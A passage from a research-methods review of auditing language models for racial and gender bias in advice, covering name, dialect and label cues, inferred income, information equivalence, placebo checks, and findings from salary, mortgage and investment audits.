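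The direct comparisons of advice are more damaging. For each cue, the team calculated the ratio between average outcomes for Black and White users in nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of eight of the nine comparisons by sex. Relying on a single cue would have led to a conclusion that differed from the direction most cues supported 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex.

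Some of these reversals involve tiny gaps, such as those in GPT-5.2's salary advice, where the ratios ranged from 0.999 to 1.018. Others are larger. OLMo, for example, recommended salaries about 8% lower when requests were in African American Vernacular English. The majority direction is not necessarily correct, because three of the cue sources were lists of names, which had nearly identical effects and so weighed heavily in the majority.

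The cues differed in how often they led the models to identify a user as Black. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of Black users, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of those with explicit labels, 9.7% of those using dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% of those with names, depending on the list, and less than 1% of those with only an earlier conversation. With an implicit cue, race is therefore itself an inferred attribute. A model may infer race from a name, and then income from the inferred race.

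A dialect cue can change the advice without any inference about race. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the advice of either other model. Models do not always report their guesses, so OLMo may still have inferred race, but the result suggests that the grammar and vocabulary of a request can affect the answer by themselves. Stating the user's race or income might not remove such a gap.

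The models' advice followed their guesses about race more closely than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it took to be Black than to those it took to be White, after adjusting for the cued race and the reading level of the prompt. The corresponding difference by cued race was $238. These results do not establish that the guess changes the advice, because nobody randomised the guesses, and the difference by guessed race was not statistically significant in a check that controlled for more features of the language.

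### Names can signal class as well as race

Most audits of hiring use names to signal race, and so do many audits of language models. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, examined New York birth records and found that mothers who chose equally distinctive Black names could differ widely in education. About 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

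Gaddis then asked 7,881 people which race they associated with different names. They identified names such as DaShawn and Tanisha as Black more often than names such as Jalen and Nia, which are more popular with highly educated Black mothers. The signals of race and class are therefore hard to separate, because a researcher who picks names from educated families to avoid signalling poverty may also weaken the signal of race.

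Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured perceptions of class directly. Across five surveys, 11,530 people in the US gave 151,899 judgements about 1,000 full names. Respondents associated White and Asian names with the most education and income, Black names with less and Hispanic names with the least.

One of the surveys resembles testing a variable by stating it. Respondents read that a person with a White or Black name had a high school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree, and then judged the person's social class. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same education, although the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. Education therefore accounts for only part of what people infer about class from a name.

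Other researchers have defended the use of names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers responded to the social class behind a name. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, used many aliases and public records to test whether people respond to the race a name signals rather than to something else. Crabtree and colleagues cite them as evidence that signals of socioeconomic status do not influence subjects in these experiments, but object that people may perceive a name differently than public records suggest. The two positions are compatible, because a reader can associate a name with poverty without acting on it.

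Names can also signal traits other than class. In *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and sex. These studies measured people's perceptions, but the LessWrong experiments with names suggested that a language model may not apply such associations to its users.

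If a name does signal class to the model, changing the name changes the mediator directly, not only through race. An auditor might compare "Emily" with "Tanisha" and find that stating an income removes most of the gap. The model may have inferred that Tanisha was Black and therefore poor, or it may have associated her name with less educated families without inferring her race. Both are effects of the name, and stating an income would reduce the gap by the same amount in either case, but only the first is an effect of race that runs through income. Comparing "DaQuan" with "Jabari" can help distinguish them, because a difference between two names that are equally common among Black families is unlikely to be an effect of race alone. It could still reflect how readily the model recognises each name as Black.

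### Differences in topic and content

Users also reveal information about themselves through the subjects they discuss. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of an earlier conversation predicted a model's advice better than the user's demographic group did. They also compared pairs of users by calculating the difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended after their conversations.

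| | Same demographic group | Different demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Discussing a different topic added $194 to the average difference in advice between users from the same group, while belonging to a different group added only $25 between users who discussed the same topic. Like flip rates, these figures ignore direction, so they measure how much advice varies between users, not the size of a demographic gap.

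A topic can still contribute to a gap if one group discusses it more than another. For example, people in Europe and the Americas were more likely to talk about pets, and the models more often advised users who had talked about pets to see a doctor about the same symptoms. It is hard to think of an inferred attribute that would explain this. The direction of a topic's effect can also depend on the model. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal advice more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

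Adding topic to a statistical model of the advice reduced the influence of demographic features by 15.1% on average. Topic can therefore be the best predictor of differences between individuals but explain only a small part of the differences between groups. The conversations were also somewhat artificial, since paid participants had written them for research on AI alignment, often from a set opening prompt.

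*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for content in a different task. The study used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, sex, race, income and other characteristics in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose ten posts to recommend from sets of 100. The team varied the instructions, for example by asking for informative or controversial posts, and how much information the models received about each post and its author.

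Even when given only the text, the models favoured some groups. The share of authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among those not recommended. All three models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 or over but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. A preference for news could therefore favour older authors even if the models did not infer age.

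Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, sentiment and other features of the posts. Before the adjustment, 78 associations between demographic categories and recommendations were statistically significant. The adjustment reduced their median size by 32.8%, and 25 were no longer significant. The team warns that this is a descriptive adjustment, not a causal mediation analysis. Other features of the text could explain more of the difference, and the models could have inferred the writers' demographics without reporting them.

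Telling the models the authors' actual demographics changed the recommendations little, but the models already had the text and figures such as likes and follower counts. The experiment did not test adding demographics to the text alone, which would be closer to an ordinary cue swap.

A cue swap can correctly measure the effect of the word "woman" and still miss much of the difference between the advice women and men receive, as in the financial advice study. This is a reason to study real prompts as well, but it doesn't show that the word has no effect.

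### Improving the comparison

A paraphrase baseline can show whether a demographic edit changes answers more than ordinary rewording does, but not which part of the cue is responsible. The name "Tanisha" might have a much larger effect than a paraphrase because of the race it signals, the class it signals, or both. Paraphrases can also accidentally change a prompt's meaning, which inflates the baseline and may hide a real effect. The most sensitive measures require the model's answer probabilities, which are not available for Claude and some other commercial models. An auditor of salary advice can instead compare average figures over many runs.

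Audits that use names can also use differences among men's names as a baseline. Replacing "James" with "Robert" changes the wording but not the apparent sex, so these differences show how much variation to expect from names alone. If the average difference between men's and women's names is no larger than the typical difference between small sets of men's names, there is little evidence that sex has an effect.

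Testing whether answers shift in a consistent direction prevents scattered changes from being mistaken for a gap, and can detect a small bias that rarely changes a final answer. The researcher should choose the expected direction in advance or use a two-sided test, since an inferred attribute can favour either group. But a consistent shift does not identify its own cause. If every woman's name in an audit also suggests a lower income than every man's name, more data will make the estimate more precise without separating the effect of sex from the effect of income.

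Using several kinds of cue helps with that problem. If a gap has the same direction with names, explicit labels and earlier conversations, a peculiarity of one cue is unlikely to explain it. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, instead of a single average, and checking what else each cue conveys, including its reading level and the social attributes it suggests. Consistent results aren't conclusive, because all the cues might convey the same additional information. If the results differ between cues, there may be no single effect of race or sex to estimate.

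Researchers then have to repeat the test of an inferred attribute for each kind of cue. Stating an income might remove the gap between two names but leave the gap between the labels "Black" and "White" unchanged. That pattern would suggest that the names had signalled class directly. The earlier example used 2,088 answers for one attribute and one model, so testing three kinds of cue separately would take 6,264.

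The sentence that states the income also needs a baseline, because adding any sentence might change the gap, even one with no useful information. Yang and colleagues used a fixed, irrelevant sentence as a second baseline in their medical experiments ("A family member came with me to the appointment"). An auditor could add a neutral sentence, similar in length to the income statement, to both the male and female prompts and measure the gap again. If the neutral sentence narrows the gap from 13 points to 9 and the income statement narrows it from 13 to 4, only 5 points of the 9-point reduction can be attributed to the income.

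## Whether stating a fact blocks only the inference about it

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's test assumes that a stated income of $140,000 affects the advice exactly as an inferred one would and changes nothing else. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt can't test this assumption, because it shows only how much a gap shrinks when the prompt is longer.

Supporters and critics of the test disagree mainly about the assumption that stating a fact blocks only the inference about it. Supporters think a careful design can come close enough to meeting this assumption. Critics think a stated fact nearly always changes the model's other guesses about the user too, so the gap may shrink for reasons that have little to do with that fact.

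### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the general version of this criticism. Political scientists often vary one detail of an invented scenario, such as whether a country is a democracy, to learn how beliefs about that detail affect opinions. Let Z be the wording that the researcher varies and B a respondent's beliefs about the background of the scenario. Information equivalence holds if:

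B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent

If stating a fact also changes other background beliefs, a difference in opinions could come from those beliefs instead of the detail the researcher is studying. The wording could even push opinions in the opposite direction to the effect of the belief itself. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed experiments of this kind and found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of them.

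What an audit needs depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Let B now stand for all the model's guesses about the user other than income. To attribute the reduction in the gap to inferred income, the researcher needs the following to hold for women, and its equivalent for men:

B(woman, income stated) = B(woman, same income inferred)

To attribute the remaining gap to the word "woman" itself, the researcher needs:

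B(woman, income stated) = B(man, income stated)

The condition for the remaining gap is much harder to meet, because a model may associate "woman" with dozens of attributes besides income. Measuring the gap among users who state their income requires neither condition.

Dafoe and colleagues predict which beliefs will change by treating respondents as "realistic Bayesians", who know roughly which features go together in the world and update accordingly. Democracies are more often European, so a respondent who reads "democracy" becomes more likely to picture Europe. Language models learn from text about the same world and may do something similar. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on using models to imitate survey respondents, gives the example that telling a model someone is 65 may also bring in assumptions about retirement, health or income.

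### What Americans assumed about a democracy

The democratic peace is the observation that democracies rarely go to war with one another. To study public opinion about it, Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans in July 2015 about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers also split respondents among three versions of the scenario, with about 1,000 in each.

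The basic version added almost nothing else about the country. Another version stated whether it had an alliance with the US, how much the two countries traded and how strong its army was. The last version described a fragile democracy where an army officer shot the president. In one ending the president survived and the country remained a democracy, while in the other he died and the army took over.

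Respondents then answered placebo questions about features that the manipulation should not affect, such as the country's region or main religion. Most of these questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would not describe the consequences of democracy. The table shows which beliefs differed between respondents who read about a democracy and those who did not. The count for the assassination story comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015).

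| Version | Background beliefs that differed |
|---|---|
| Basic | All ten |
| Details stated | Large differences in region, wealth, religion, race and oil reserves; smaller ones in alliance, trade, joint military exercises and investment; none in military spending |
| Assassination story | Small differences in region, religion and race |

Stating details therefore balanced beliefs about those details and closely related ones, such as joint exercises, but had almost no effect on other beliefs. Even beliefs about alliances and trade differed slightly, perhaps partly because the description gave the present situation and the questions asked about the past.

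The story worked better because whether a bullet hits the head or the shoulder has nothing to do with a country's religion. The story also changed beliefs about democracy itself slightly less than the basic version did (by 4.3 points instead of 5.5, on a scale from −10 to 10), which could account for some of the improvement but not most of it.

The main result is somewhat reassuring for supporters of stating the variable. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in all three versions, and by similar amounts, so the unbalanced beliefs did not change the conclusion.

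Another of the team's experiments is closer to an audit of advice. The political scientist Christopher DeSante had studied whether Americans support less welfare for Black applicants because of racial hostility or because they assume the applicants work less hard. He varied the applicant's name and, in some versions, included an assessment of the applicant as a worker. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated this, including the assessment removed most of the differences in what respondents assumed about applicants named Latoya and Emily, such as their work history and criminal record. But respondents still thought Latoya more likely to have grown up poor and to have another child soon. A remaining gap in support could come from those assumptions, so it would not prove racial hostility.

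### Models also fill in the scenario

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem when they had GPT-4o Mini simulate a shopper. They varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal level. When a product's price was higher, the model also inferred that the shopper had paid more last time and that a rival brand cost more. An experiment with real shoppers would hold both constant. The simulated shoppers bought more as the price rose from zero, then bought less, whereas 991 Americans who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose.

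Giving each simulated shopper an age, income and other demographic details improved the results but didn't fully correct them. Setting the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26 caused a new problem, because the simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and refused it if it cost more. This turned the demand curve into a step. Real shoppers often don't know what the rival costs, or prefer one brand anyway.

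Gui and Toubia then gave the model more and more facts about real survey respondents and compared its predictions with those people's choices. The table shows the average error in the predicted probability of buying at selected stages.

| Number of facts | Most recent addition | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Demographics, religion and politics | 0.225 |
| 15 | How readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
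| 18 | Aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 25 | Environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

They suggest that the model gave too much weight to facts that real shoppers would ignore. This is plausible, but they added the facts in only one order. The big improvement came from a fact about spending, and many of the later facts had less to do with groceries. The pattern may therefore depend as much on which facts they added as on how many.

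Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. The prompt "The product costs $5. Do you buy it?" could mean "What would a customer do if somebody set the price to $5?" or "What do customers do when they happen to find it at $5?" The answers differ, so no model can get both right from the same words. In the new prompt, they explained that the survey drew the price at random from a given range. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, they also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

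Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, used placebo questions to look for the same problem in six models. In one experiment, models played people of a given age and sex, read one of two leading statements, and then answered a political survey question. In separate conversations, the simulated people gave their race, party, citizenship and other traits that reading one sentence would not normally change in a real person. The traits they reported differed depending on which statement they had read.

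When Lin and colleagues specified region, income, education and marital status, the imbalance increased in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It fell once they also specified religion and facts chosen for each survey question. An auditor who states an income and a few standard demographics could likewise make the model's other guesses less balanced.

These researchers wanted models to predict people, so they counted any departure from human behaviour as an error. An audit of advice has no such benchmark. If a model infers a lower income from "woman", the auditor wants to measure that inference. The error rates therefore don't apply directly to an audit, but the behaviour behind them matters. Changing one fact in a prompt can change a model's assumptions about others, and a fact can have more influence when the prompt states it than when the model infers it. Either effect would violate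 the test's assumption that stating a fact blocks only the inference about it.

### When an unstated attribute carries the remaining gap

A prompt might read, "I'm a woman and I earn $140,000. What share of my savings should I hold in equities?" In the invented equity example, the model recommends 76% to a woman with a higher income and 80% to a man with the same income. The 4-point gap looks like a reaction to the word "woman".

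Suppose, however, that the model recommends 84 to higher earners it takes to be comfortable with risk and 68 to those it takes to be cautious, regardless of sex. If it assumes that half the women and a quarter of the men are cautious, the averages are:

Women: 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 68 = 76

Men: 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 68 = 80

The entire remaining gap comes from a guess about the user's comfort with risk. Adding "I'm comfortable with risk" to both prompts would remove the gap, provided the sentence didn't change any other guesses. The same problem arises in the welfare experiment with the assumption that Latoya grew up poor.

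### When the same income implies different things about women and men

"I'm a woman and I earn $200,000" and "I'm a man and I earn $200,000" state the same income. But fewer women than men earn that much, so a model that has learned this might draw a stronger conclusion about the woman.

Suppose a model assumes that 200 in every 1,000 applicants of either sex are exceptional at their jobs, and recommends paying them $20,000 more. It also assumes that the following numbers of applicants earn $200,000.

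| | Exceptional, earning $200,000 | Others earning $200,000 | Share of these earners who are exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (per 1,000) | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Women (per 1,000) | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Without a stated income, the model treats 20% of both sexes as exceptional. Stating an income of $200,000 raises this to 50% for men and 80% for women. Because the model recommends $20,000 more for people it treats as exceptional, the average recommendation rises by $6,000 more for women than for men (0.3 × $20,000). If the model also recommends $6,000 less in direct response to the word "woman", stating the income closes the gap. The auditor would conclude that the gap had run through income, although all of it was direct.

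Stating an income can also remove a gap that runs through a different attribute. Suppose a model recommends $10,000 less to anyone it infers has taken a career break, and ignores income. It infers a break for 40% of women and 10% of men, so the average gap is $3,000. People who have taken a break rarely earn $200,000, so stating that income might reduce these figures to 6% and 1%. The gap would then fall by five-sixths, to $500, even though the model's inference about income never affected the advice.

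Dafoe and colleagues give an example of how stating one detail can make another more informative. They report a correlation between democracy and Islam of −0.47 worldwide and −0.67 in the Middle East. Setting the scenario in the Middle East would therefore lead respondents to infer more about religion from the word "democracy". In an audit, "I work part time" might similarly lead the model to infer more from the user's gender, if it associates part-time work with children for women and with study for men.

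### When a stated number takes over the answer

A model might respond to "I'm a woman and I earn $90,000. What salary should I ask for in my next job?" by adding 10%, and suggest the same $99,000 to a man. Without the stated income, it might have started from figures it associates with women or men in the user's occupation. The gap would then disappear because the model chose the number differently, which reveals little about why the gap existed. Current pay is a particularly risky attribute to state in a salary audit because the model can calculate an answer directly from it.

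The Coca-Cola result shows how completely one stated number can determine a decision, and stated preferences can do the same. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) reports that models playing simulated games about dividing money chose equal outcomes when told that they cared only about equity. Without such an instruction, some models maximised the total payout and others tended to be selfish. An instruction about what to value is stronger than a fact about pay, so this result is only a rough guide to what stating an income might do.

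A model that relied on nothing but the stated income would still pass the earlier check of comparing the advice at $45,000 and $140,000.

### Checks and their costs

An auditor can check for each of these failures, but this takes more data. The earlier design required 348 answers in each of six cells, or 2,088 in total. The table shows how many more answers each check would require with the same number per cell.

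| Check | What it can reveal | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| One placebo question in all six cells | Whether other guesses differ by group or change when the prompt states an income | 2,088 |
| An irrelevant fact of equal length | Whether any added sentence narrows the gap | 696 |
| One more stated income | Whether the advice follows a simple rule or jumps at a threshold | 696 |
| A second attribute, with two values, stated jointly with each income | Whether that attribute carries the remaining gap | 2,784 |
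| A stated random assignment in all six cells | Whether the gap depends on what the model infers from the cue or income | 2,088 |

Placebo questions are the most informative check. After stating an income, the auditor might ask the model whether the user has children or is comfortable with risk. If the answers still differ between women and men, one of those attributes could explain the remaining gap. If the difference changes when the prompt states an income, the statement has probably affected more than the model's guess about income. Each question needs its own copy of the conversation, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so that it cannot influence the advice.

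Lin and colleagues measure imbalance with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If the model guesses that 60% of women and 45% of men have children, the distance is 0.15. Chance alone will make the distance larger than zero, so the auditor should also calculate it for two batches of answers to the same prompt. The questions need to be about attributes that could affect the advice and that the model might link to the cue. A question about eye colour would probably produce balanced answers, which would prove very little.

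Balanced answers can also be misleading, because a model may not disclose its guesses. In a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users discussed interests stereotypically associated with Asian people. A probe of Gemma 2's activations classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of these conversations and 7.4% of neutral ones. Yet when users asked directly about their own demographics, at most 2% of the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group. A probe is therefore a useful second check when the auditor has access to the activations. Asking the model which fact determined its advice is a poor substitute, since *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that models' explanations only partly matched the attributes that drove their choices.

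The auditor should also ask about the stated attribute, in case the model doesn't retain it. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations about stereotyped interests, Llama 3.1's activations contradicted the user's stated gender up to 38.6% of the time. But after six rounds of neutral conversation, all three models still treated the user's stated socio-economic status as the most likely one in at least 99% of cases.

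An irrelevant fact is easy to add, but few facts are completely irrelevant. Even "A family member came with me" suggests that the user has a family. An irrelevant sentence of equal length may also attract less attention than a dollar figure, so including an arbitrary number, such as a customer reference, would make the comparison fairer.

Testing several stated values can reveal a rule that testing only two would miss. If the model always recommends 10% more than the stated pay, or its equity advice jumps at one particular income, the stated number may be determining the advice. But such a rule may be sensible, and finding one doesn't show how the model chose its advice when the prompt gave no income.

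Stating several attributes together is the most direct way to address a gap that runs through an attribute the auditor left out. But long lists produce unlikely users, and the model may give minor facts too much weight. Dafoe and colleagues point out that no Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, so respondents had no real example to help them imagine one. Lin and colleagues instead add facts in small batches and stop when the placebo answers are similar enough. An auditor who does this should set the similarity threshold in advance, to avoid stopping at whichever list gives the most convenient result.

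**A stated random assignment** could block many inferences at once. For investment advice, the prompt might include "I won $200,000 in a lottery", which is no evidence about the winner's talent or education. But people may need different advice about a prize than about a salary. A lottery may also fail to block some inferences. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, people imagined winning or losing a lottery for free childcare at work, and the result still affected their beliefs about the employer, perhaps because winners assumed that the company offered more places.

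Randomising the cue is harder still. Dafoe and colleagues considered describing identical twins whose skin tones differ because of a rare mutation, but decided they would learn little about racial discrimination from such an odd case. An auditor could write "We chose this user's sex by tossing a coin." A model that reasoned perfectly would then infer nothing about income, children or risk from the word "woman", so any remaining gap would be a direct effect of the stated sex.

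That sentence also reveals the test. Researchers usually hide an experiment's design from human participants, who might otherwise give the answers they think the researchers want. A model trained to avoid discrimination might likewise give women and men the same advice if it could tell that someone was comparing them. Gui and Toubia could check against real shoppers whether revealing the design improved their predictions, but an auditor has no such comparison. Real users don't mention coin tosses, so a gap that disappears with this prompt may remain in the advice they receive.

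## What happened to the gaps when facts or instructions were added

Researchers have added facts and instructions to prompts in several audits, but rarely to test whether demographic gaps run through inferred attributes. The gaps closed in some audits, remained in others and occasionally widened. Much depended on which fact was added and what the model still had to infer.

### Prices, salaries and ratings as anchors

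*What's in a Name?*, which Salinas, Haim and Nyarko published in 2024 and revised in 2025, was an early audit that varied how much information the model received. They asked GPT-4 questions such as how much to offer for a used bicycle, and changed only the seller's name. Each name signalled both race and sex, such as Jamal Washington or Claire Becker. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers.

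The 42 prompts cover 14 questions at three levels of detail. The lowest level gives little more than the name and the item, job or contest. The middle level adds a description, such as a bicycle's model and year, and the highest also adds a number, such as the bicycle's market value. The table shows the gap in GPT-4's average answers (White names minus Black names) for six of the questions.

| Question | Name only | Description added | Number added | What the number was |
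|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $80 | $4 | $0 | Market value |
| Offer for a car | $2,308 | $24 | $146 | Market value |
| Offer for a house | −$3,152 | $26,818 | $263 | Listed price |
| Salary for a software developer | −$1,340 | −$30 | −$20 | Previous salary |
| Salary for a lawyer | −$527 | $2,110 | −$340 | Previous salary |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points | Campaign funds raised |

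Adding a number to the prompt brought most of the gaps close to zero. When the prompt included only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested offering $154 to bicycle sellers with White names and $74 to those with Black names. When the prompt also said that the bicycle was worth $500, GPT-4 suggested $394 for both.

Stating a bicycle's market value is a different test from stating a user's income, because the value describes the bicycle rather than the seller and nearly answers the question. Without it, GPT-4 might have guessed that Jamal owned a cheaper bicycle or would accept less money, or it might have associated his name with smaller numbers. Stating the value leaves little room for any of these, so the closed gap does not show which one caused the original difference.

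The sports questions asked where a new athlete would rank in a top 100. When the prompt said that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, GPT-4's average answer was 45th for every group in all four sports, with no variation. When the prompt described a basketball player's skills but gave no range, players with Black names averaged about 16th and those with White names about 22nd.

Some of the other numbers were facts about the person, such as a previous salary, so adding them comes closer to testing an inferred attribute. But a simple rule could often turn these numbers into an answer too. GPT-4 seems mostly to have rounded the old salary up. It offered software developers who had earned $105,000 an average of almost exactly $110,000, whatever their race or sex, and lawyers who had earned $128,000 about $129,000 to $130,000.

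In the chess question, the prompt gave the named player a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600. GPT-4 put the named player's chance of winning at 76% for every group. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the same figure:

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

No such formula converts campaign funds into a chance of winning an election, and adding the amount raised created a gap. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for Chicago's city council the same 43% chance when the prompt included no fundraising figure. When the prompt stated that the candidate had raised $300,000, the chance rose to 52% for White candidates but only 45% for Black candidates. The model may have treated the same sum as stronger evidence of a White candidate's support, much as a salary of $200,000 can imply different things about a woman and a man.

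This result may not generalise. Stating the funds raised produced no comparable gap in the mayoral and Senate questions, and GPT-4o gave both groups of council candidates a 62% chance. Each question also had only one wording at each level of detail, so a quirk of phrasing could have contributed.

### Descriptions that leave out the important fact

Descriptions without a number had mixed effects. The racial gap in car offers almost disappeared when the prompt to GPT-4 identified the car as a 2015 Honda Accord. Adding the car's value then reopened a gap of $146, which is only about 1% of the offer, but the confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap.

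In the house question, by contrast, adding facts produced a racial gap. There was no clear gap when the prompt gave only the seller's name. When it also gave the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the year of construction, the size of the house and its plot, and its location in Austin, Texas, GPT-4's suggested offers were $26,818 higher for White sellers. Some answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

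Salinas, Haim and Nyarko suggest that the racial difference may be larger for one type of house than for houses in general. When the prompt gave the size and the city, the neighbourhood was one of the main things left for GPT-4 to infer. Stating some facts can therefore make the model's inferences about the others more important. To check whether GPT-4's assumption about the neighbourhood caused the gap, an auditor could add the neighbourhood to the prompt without a price.

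Lawyers' salaries showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 suggested offering men $3,638 more than women when the prompt gave only the name and job, and $5,235 more when it added that the candidate was 35 with three years of experience. Adding the previous salary reversed the gap, and women were offered $605 more than men. An auditor who had added only experience might have concluded that the gap did not depend on inferred attributes.

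### A racial gap in mortgage decisions with the finances stated

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used prompts with far more financial information. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, which gave each applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, property value and state. They created six versions of each application by adding a line giving the applicant's race as Black or White, and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions, and at what interest rate.

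The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants with identical finances, and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. A White applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much, or by about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much.

These gaps are controlled direct effects, because both groups have the same stated finances. If the model used the figures it was given, guesses about income, debts or credit scores cannot explain the gaps. It clearly used the credit score, since a 61-point increase lowered the recommended rate by 0.69 points. But the applications did not include information about savings, job security or neighbourhood, and a guess about any of these could have produced the remaining gap.

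The approval gap was also smaller when the prompt stated a higher credit score. Bowen and colleagues' regression implies a gap of about 14 points at a score of 640, 9 at 715 and 3 at 790, so a test using only the highest score would have found little difference. Every prompt stated the applicant's finances, so the results can't show how much this information reduced any original gap.

The team also tried less explicit cues while keeping the financial information the same. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. In another test, the team replaced the race line with a city. Using the city with the largest share of Black residents in each state, rather than the smallest, raised rates by 0.06 points and did not significantly change approvals. Names and cities are weaker evidence of race, but an explicit race line may also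 attract more attention.

Applicants aged 70 were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be approved than those aged 30, and their interest rates were 0.17 percentage points higher. Stating a 70-year-old's current income doesn't reveal what they will earn over a 30-year loan, so the model could still have inferred their future income. The team found no significant difference between men and women.

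All eight models the team tested in April 2024, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more, and the smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered 74% of the prompts about Black applicants and nearly 100% of those about White applicants. Its approval gap of 9.8 points therefore excludes about a quarter of the prompts about Black applicants, and could have been larger or smaller if it had answered every prompt.

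In conference slides also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2026), the team reported on another 1,000 loans, this time with the borrowers' actual race and credit scores. The table shows how much higher the model's recommended interest rates were for Black borrowers.

| | Race not in the prompt | Race in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting for finances | 0.30 points | 0.68 points |
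| After adjusting for credit score, debts and loan size relative to property value | 0.06 points | 0.43 points |

The model recommended higher rates on average for Black borrowers even when it didn't know anyone's race, and differences in borrowers' finances account for most of this gap. Disclosing race added another 0.38 points. The financial advice study makes a similar distinction between what people write and how the model responds to a label.

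The extra 0.38 points might reflect a belief that Black borrowers are more likely to miss payments. Bowen and colleagues found no significant racial difference in late payments, but the estimate is imprecise. About 10% of borrowers fell behind, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black borrowers from 7 percentage points lower to 9 percentage points higher.

### Investment advice when the prompt gives some of the facts

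Users rarely give as much detail about themselves as a mortgage application contains. Choukhmane and colleagues had people write their own requests for financial advice, and only 34% of the descriptions of their finances included a dollar amount. About 40% of the requests for investment advice mentioned the writer's attitude to risk.

The team took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start. In GPT-5.2's advice, the female label lowered the recommended share of savings in diversified equity funds by an average of 0.54 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.25 to 0.83). This effect is the one-third of the gap that does not depend on what people wrote.

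Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may have used the label to infer how the user felt about risk or how secure their income was, or may have reproduced a stereotype. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because most prompts left out at least some of the relevant facts. In a separate check on their saving and rebalancing findings, they added each simulated person's full finances to the prompt. Repeating the gender experiment with those prompts would come close to testing what happens to the gap when the prompt states the inferred attribute.

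Labels for race had little effect. "I am Black" changed the recommended equity share by 0.03 points compared with "I am White", with an interval of about −0.3 to 0.4. A reduction as large as the one for the female label is therefore unlikely, but one half as large remains plausible. The team warns that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements of race, so names or dialect could still affect the advice.

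The mortgage study found the opposite pattern, with a clear gap by race and no significant gap by sex. Both the models and the questions were different. Investment advice depends partly on comfort with risk, which people often associate with sex, while a lending decision depends on expectations about repayment. If models draw on different stereotypes for different questions, a result for one kind of advice is weak evidence about another, whether the stereotype leads to a guess about the user or affects the answer directly.

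Another comparison gave chatbots more facts about the user, but it is weaker evidence. According to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the same three scenarios and varied only the person's race and gender. In the first, a 30-year-old with a full-time job, an unemployed spouse, two children, no mortgage and an income of $100,000 asked how much to keep for emergencies. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 in every case.

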